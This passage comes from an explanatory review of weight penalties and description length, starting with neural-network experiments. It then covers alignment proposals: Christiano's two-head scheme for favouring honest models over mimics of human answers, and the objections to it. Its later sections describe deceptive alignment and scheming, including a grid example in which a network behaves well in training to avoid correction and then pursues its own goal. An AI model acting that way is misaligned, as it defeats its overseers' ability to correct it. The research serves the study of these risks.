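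Each language had a small recurrent network whose predicted probabilities match the true ones. Two of these reference networks were built by hand, and the others came from earlier genetic searches. Starting with a good network makes it possible to test whether an objective keeps it, without having to find it first. The encoding length covers the network's units, connections, activation functions and weights, with the weights written as fractions.

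The genetic search from the first section compared this encoding length with the L1 and L2 penalties. For each search, the table gives the selected network's encoding length in bits and the percentage by which its test loss differed from the best possible value.

| Language | Reference network | True encoding length | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 | 139 (0.1%) | 460 (0.2%) | 600 (11.4%) |
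| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 | 241 (0.0%) | 366 (0.1%) | 602 (3.2%) |
| Two kinds of brackets | 579 | 327 (2.0%) | 1,629 (16.1%) | 2,248 (21.3%) |
| Nested sums | 967 | 431 (−0.4%) | 1,268 (1.0%) | 1,200 (1.4%) |
| Fragment of English | 870 | 414 (2.0%) | 1,215 (12.6%) | 1,330 (21.0%) |

Penalizing the true encoding length kept the reference network for the two counting languages and replaced the larger reference networks with shorter ones. For the language with two kinds of brackets, the shorter network was slightly less accurate, but its encoding was 252 bits shorter and the data needed only a few extra bits. The L1 and L2 penalties always produced longer networks. Many of these gave some correct symbol a probability of zero, which makes the loss infinite, so Abudy and colleagues replaced zeros with a tiny probability. The English network with the shortest encoding also gave some correct symbol a probability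 of zero.

People usually apply L1 and L2 to networks with a fixed structure, but the search in these runs could change the structure as well as the weights. When only the weights could change, the three penalties gave almost identical test losses on the two counting languages. The differences remained large on the fragment of English, at 0.8% for the true encoding length, 12.7% for L1 and 39.3% for L2. Each figure comes from a single random seed.

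Gradient descent can't use the true encoding length, so in their third experiment Abudy and colleagues compared L1, L2 and no penalty. They started from reference networks with smooth activation functions. The table shows the results for aⁿbⁿ.

| Network | Encoding length of the weights, bits | Test loss above the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 274 | 0.1% |
| No penalty | 5,524 | 0.2% |
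| L1 | 5,854 | 0.5% |
| L2 | 5,610 | 0.3% |

In all three runs, the description of the weights became about twenty times longer. The penalties caused very little of this increase, which was just as large without them. It comes mainly from how the code handles precision. The weights hardly moved, and the sum of their absolute values fell only from 56.9 to 56.2 with the L1 penalty. But a weight that moves from 7 to 6.9873 is stored as the fraction 69,873/10,000, and the encoding includes every digit whether or not it affects the predictions. Rounding the trained weights before encoding them, or adding noise to them, would have removed many of those bits.

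The changes in test loss are better evidence against the penalties, although they are small. The largest was on single matched brackets, where the loss started 0.8% above the best possible value and ended 5.0% above it with L1, 4.4% with L2 and 1.0% with no penalty.

### Whether theorem and experiment conflict

Musat proved that the smallest weights correspond to the shortest program, while Abudy and colleagues found that penalties on weight size lead away from short networks. These results don't formally contradict each other, because the experiments didn't meet the theorem's conditions. They differed in the coefficient and, more importantly, in the precision of the weights.

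The choice of coefficient can change how networks are ranked. For single matched brackets, the network that the L2 search selected encodes the training data in 65 fewer bits than the reference network, but its sum of squared weights is 9.7 higher. A coefficient above 6.7 bits per unit would therefore have ranked the reference network above it, though some third network might then have beaten both. The theorem's formula gives a coefficient of about 10.7 for a total length near 1,657 bits and a grid spacing of 1. This is only a rough guide, because the theorem describes a different type of network in the limit of very long programs. In the gradient descent runs, by contrast, the penalty seems to have been too strong. On the same language, L1 training lowered the sum of absolute weights by 0.69 but lengthened the encoded data by 17 bits, which is an improvement only if each unit of weight counts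 for at least 25 bits.

For aⁿbⁿ, no L2 coefficient would have made the reference network score better than the network that the L2 search selected. The selected network has a smaller sum of squares, 2.9 compared with 15.0, and also fits the training data better. However, its test loss is 11.4% above the best possible value, and its encoding takes 600 bits, compared with 139 for the reference network.

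The theorem excludes such a network by fixing the grid. When every non-zero weight is at least δ in size, a network can store more information only by using more non-zero weights or larger ones, and both increase the penalty. If precision is unlimited, weights can store information in their later digits with almost no change in size. The theorem therefore supports weight decay as a measure of program length only when something else limits precision, such as rounding or noise during training.

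Ordinary networks fall between these cases. Computers store their weights with fixed precision, but 16 or 32 bits per weight can still hold a lot of information in the later digits. Testing the theorem directly would mean training a looped transformer with weights on a coarse grid and a calibrated coefficient. Rounding the weights to this grid would again remove the gradient, so training would need a substitute such as the straight-through estimator.

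## Weight penalties as a way to favour honest models

Weight penalties have a further use in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Two networks can give identical answers on every training example but work so differently inside that only one stays reliable after training. Their data costs are equal, but a weight penalty could favour the reliable network if it has the shorter description.

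Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, based a proposal on this idea in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). His example is a network that receives several days of video and answers questions about what happens next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. People write the training answers after the events have happened.

### Two models with the same answers

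An honest model would translate each question into the terms of its internal model of the world, look up the answer and report it. A mimic would use the same world model to predict what the people writing the training answers would say. Christiano calls these the intended model and the instrumental model. They give the same answers as long as people answer correctly. But if someone blackmails Alice and hides it well, the honest model reports the blackmail, while the mimic gives the answer of a person who didn't notice it.

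The mimic may well have the shorter description. A good world model already represents people and how they talk, so the mimic only has to point to the part that represents their written answers. The honest model needs its own rules for putting the world model's contents into words. For illustration, Christiano supposes that the world model takes a trillion bits, the honest model's rules take 10,000 and the mimic's pointer takes 1,000. An ordinary penalty on description length would then favour the mimic by 9,000 bits.

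### Recovering the 10,000 bits

Christiano's remedy is to train one network with two output parts, called heads, one honest and one a mimic, and to describe its weights in two stages:

1. The first stage describes both heads and half of the world model, but nothing about how people answer questions. This takes half a trillion bits plus 11,000.
2. The second stage describes the rest of the world model, including the people. It considers only those settings of the weights for which the two heads agree on the training questions.

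The restriction shortens the second stage. A receiver who has the first stage can in principle work out which settings make the heads agree, so the sender only has to specify which of those to use. The heads agree when the people in the world model use language correctly. If a random setting produces such people with probability 2^−10,000, the restriction saves 10,000 bits. The total is then a trillion bits plus 1,000, the same as for the mimic alone.

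*Understanding the two-head strategy for teaching ML to answer questions honestly* (2022) gives the general rule that if a model imposes a condition that would hold by chance with probability q, the procedure multiplies that model's probability by 1/q. At best, the honest model and the mimic end up about equally probable. Christiano saw no way to save more bits, because training can always make the heads agree by turning the mimic into a copy of the honest head, which takes at most the same 10,000 bits.

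To break the tie, he adds a more careful labelling process, in which people use more evidence and help from AI systems. The training data then include some questions that the quick labels get wrong and the careful labels get right. A mimic of the quick labels no longer fits the data, and a mimic of the careful labels takes perhaps 2,000 bits. The table shows what each remaining pair of heads adds to the trillion bits for the world model. Only the main head has to fit the careful labels.

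| Main head | Other head | Bits for the heads | Bits saved by agreement | Net bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Quick mimic | 11,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Honest | Careful mimic | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Honest | Honest | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Careful mimic | Careful mimic | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Careful mimic | Honest | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Careful mimic | Quick mimic | at least 2,000 | at most 1,000 | at least 1,000 |

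An honest main head wins by up to 1,000 bits, under assumptions that Christiano himself calls "somewhat-heroic".

Mistakes in the careful labels can easily undo this. Suppose the honest model gives a wrong label a probability of 0.001, while a mimic gives it a probability close to 1. Each wrong label then takes about 10 more bits to encode with the honest model than with the mimic, so a hundred of them cancel a 1,000-bit advantage. Christiano therefore prefers to train on comparisons between two answers, and only where people are confident which one is better.

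### A Gaussian prior in place of program length

These bit counts assume a prior based on something like program length, which has no gradient. For a real network, Christiano replaced it with the squared distance of the weights from their starting values θ₀. This is a Gaussian prior centred on the starting weights, or weight decay towards them instead of towards zero. If θ₁ denotes the weights after the first stage and θ₂ the final weights, training maximises

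$$L(\theta_2) - \|\theta_1-\theta_0\|^2 - \|\theta_2-\theta_1\|^2 - \lambda C(\theta_2) - \ln\!\int e^{-\|\theta-\theta_1\|^2-\lambda C(\theta)}\,d\theta.$$

L is the log probability of the training answers, and C measures how much the heads disagree. The integral is small when few settings near θ₁ make the heads agree, so the last term represents the bits saved. Computing it exactly would require a separate optimisation for every value of θ₁. Christiano hoped to avoid this by alternating small updates to θ₁ and θ₂.

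One commenter asked how a distance between weights could count as bits, and another replied that a Gaussian prior converts distance to bits once someone has chosen its width. The first commenter also doubted that "spending bits" describes gradient descent, which moves in small steps rather than drawing whole networks from a prior.

Christiano pointed out a more specific flaw in the Gaussian version. Suppose a weight has to move a distance of 2 in total. Moving it 2 in one stage adds 4 to the penalty, while moving it 1 in each stage adds only 2. The penalty favours splitting every change equally between the stages, whatever the weight does, but the argument depends on the rules for language being in the first stage and the people in the second. A penalty on absolute distances would add 2 either way. He wrote that he didn't "particularly believe" this formulation would work, though the general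 approach still interested him.

In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), Evan Hubinger, who worked on the idea with Christiano, described a deeper problem. The first stage can impose any condition on the second using only the bits needed to describe that condition. A mimic can use this too, for example by requiring the world model to predict one part of every training video from another part. Very few world models can do that, so the condition saves a great many bits. The honest model can impose the same condition, but the condition may already determine most of what the world model contains about language. In that case, requiring the heads to agree saves few additional bits, and the honest rules again add many bits to the total.

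Hubinger called this problem "essentially fatal" to the original proposal. Checking the condition on all possible inputs, not just the training data, would mostly remove it. But then the heads can't be required to agree on questions that people wouldn't understand, and training can exploit this exception by filling the world model with people who understand nothing. He considered this second problem basically fatal to the revised version, though he suggested ways to look for a repair.

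### When the honest model grows

In a follow-up, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano considered a network whose world model doesn't use human concepts. It might represent small moving parts where people see objects, or classify plants without a category for trees. To answer honestly, the network then has to map its concepts to human ones. A mimic can instead predict what the cameras will show and what a person would conclude from it. Christiano thought it very plausible that the mimic is simpler in this case even with the two-stage scheme, although he wasn't confident in the argument.

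Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) raise a more general objection in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They study a "reporter", a network trained to answer questions by reading the internal calculations of a larger predictor. Here the mimic has to contain a model of a person, so a complexity penalty might favour honesty at first. But the honest reporter's description can grow with the predictor, while the mimic's stays the same length. For example, if the predictor works with atoms or fields, the rules for counting the people in a room may become very long. The mimic is then simpler once the predictor is large enough.

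Christiano and colleagues expect essentially every complexity penalty, including weight decay, to fail in this case. They were looking for a method that works however the predictor turns out, so one plausible counterexample was enough to reject a penalty. It doesn't follow that weight decay favours mimics in typical networks. They had more hope for penalties on computing time, because an honest reporter may be able to reuse the predictor's calculations.

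### Whether simple goals are bad goals

Christiano and colleagues note that the same kind of penalty might help against networks that behave well only to get through training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) gives reasons to expect the opposite from a penalty on description length. The paper is about learned optimisers, trained networks that search for actions that score well on some internal objective. Listing every turn in a long maze takes many more bits than describing a general method for solving mazes. A strong enough preference for short descriptions could therefore produce a network that searches, even if it trains on only one maze.

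The penalty also applies to the objective. If every door in training is red, "reach a door" and "reach something red" lead to the same behaviour. Many more objectives match the intended one in training than match it everywhere, so the simplest objective that matches in training is probably not the intended one. The paper compares this with evolution, where people would have needed an inborn model of DNA to care directly about spreading their genes, whereas food and pain are closely related to sensory input.

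A learned optimiser might also behave well in training to keep its objective from being changed, which the paper calls deceptive alignment. In its example, a network's objective is to reach corner B of a grid, but its trainers want it to reach corner A. There are two training episodes and three later ones. If the network goes to B in training, the trainers correct it, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it keeps its objective and reaches B in all three later ones. Deceptive alignment requires an objective that extends beyond the current episode, some knowledge of the training process and an expectation that correction will end.

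Once such a network always behaves well in training, the data cost hardly affects its objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization* notes that a description-length penalty can still affect it. The penalty would then shorten the objective, but nothing would make it more like the intended one.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith expects the advantage of a simpler goal to be quite small. This worries him less than the counting argument, according to which training is likely to produce a goal that leads to scheming because far more goals lead to scheming than to good behaviour. He also questions whether a network's goal is a separate part that training can swap for another. In people, goals are mixed up with habits, tastes and patterns of attention. If networks are similar, a goal that is simple to state may not save many weights, because changing it would mean changing much of the network.

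Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject both arguments. They point to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. Almost every function that fits those examples gets the other sums wrong, yet the network generalised. They also object to the simplicity argument because a network that gives a constant answer outside its training set might also seem simple. And if the code gives short descriptions to likely networks, calling a network simple is just another way of saying it is likely.

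Counting bits weakens the comparison with addition. A network that adds correctly on 992 random problems and gives a constant answer elsewhere has to store a list of those problems, which takes about 18,000 bits on top of the rule for addition. A description-length penalty therefore strongly favours the network that generalises. A deceptive network doesn't need such a list if it can recognise training from context. One commenter on the essay argues that a highly capable network would have the necessary planning ability anyway, so almost any goal would fit the training data.

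Another commenter cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which a video game's coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The network learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed this, although countless stranger goals would also have fitted the data. That supports Belrose and Pope on ordinary generalisation, but these networks couldn't plan around their training, so the experiment doesn't test deception. The dispute was still active in May 2026, when *Counting arguments in AI safety* described such arguments as holding only "absent any strong reason" to expect the rarer outcome. A suitable prior over weights could be such a reason, if someone could show which goals it favours.

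### How precise the penalty would have to be

In Christiano's illustration, the penalty has to detect a difference of at most 1,000 bits in a trillion, or one part in a billion. The description lengths of two goals could differ by much less. If a world model already contains a thousand concepts, pointing to any one of them takes about 10 bits, and a better code might shorten that by only a few bits.

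Weight decay would have to be extremely well calibrated to detect a 1,000-bit preference for honesty. If a billion weights each end up one prior standard deviation from where they started, the Gaussian penalty is 500 million nats, and 1,000 bits is about 1.4 millionths of that. Weight changes that don't affect the predictions can easily change the penalty by more than 1,000 bits. Rescaling a single hidden unit, as in the earlier example, can add 141 bits to the weight KL, so rescaling eight such units would outweigh the preference for honesty.

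The measured failures of optimisation are larger still. In the parity experiment of Shaw and colleagues, training from random weights ended about 2.8 million bits above a known solution, roughly 300 times the 9,000 bits that separate Christiano's two models. Nobody measured honesty in that experiment, so the comparison is an inference. An excess that was the same for both models would cancel out, but a 1% difference in the excess would be 28,000 bits, enough to reverse the ranking.

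Even if a penalty ranks a finished honest model above a finished mimic, it may not lead training from the mimic to the honest model. Gradient descent would have to build the rules for language before it could discard the mimic's pointer. Building them would raise the weight cost while the data cost stayed the same. The penalty would probably have to act before the mimic forms, but Hinton and van Camp found that applying the full weight cost at the start of training can stop a network from learning anything.
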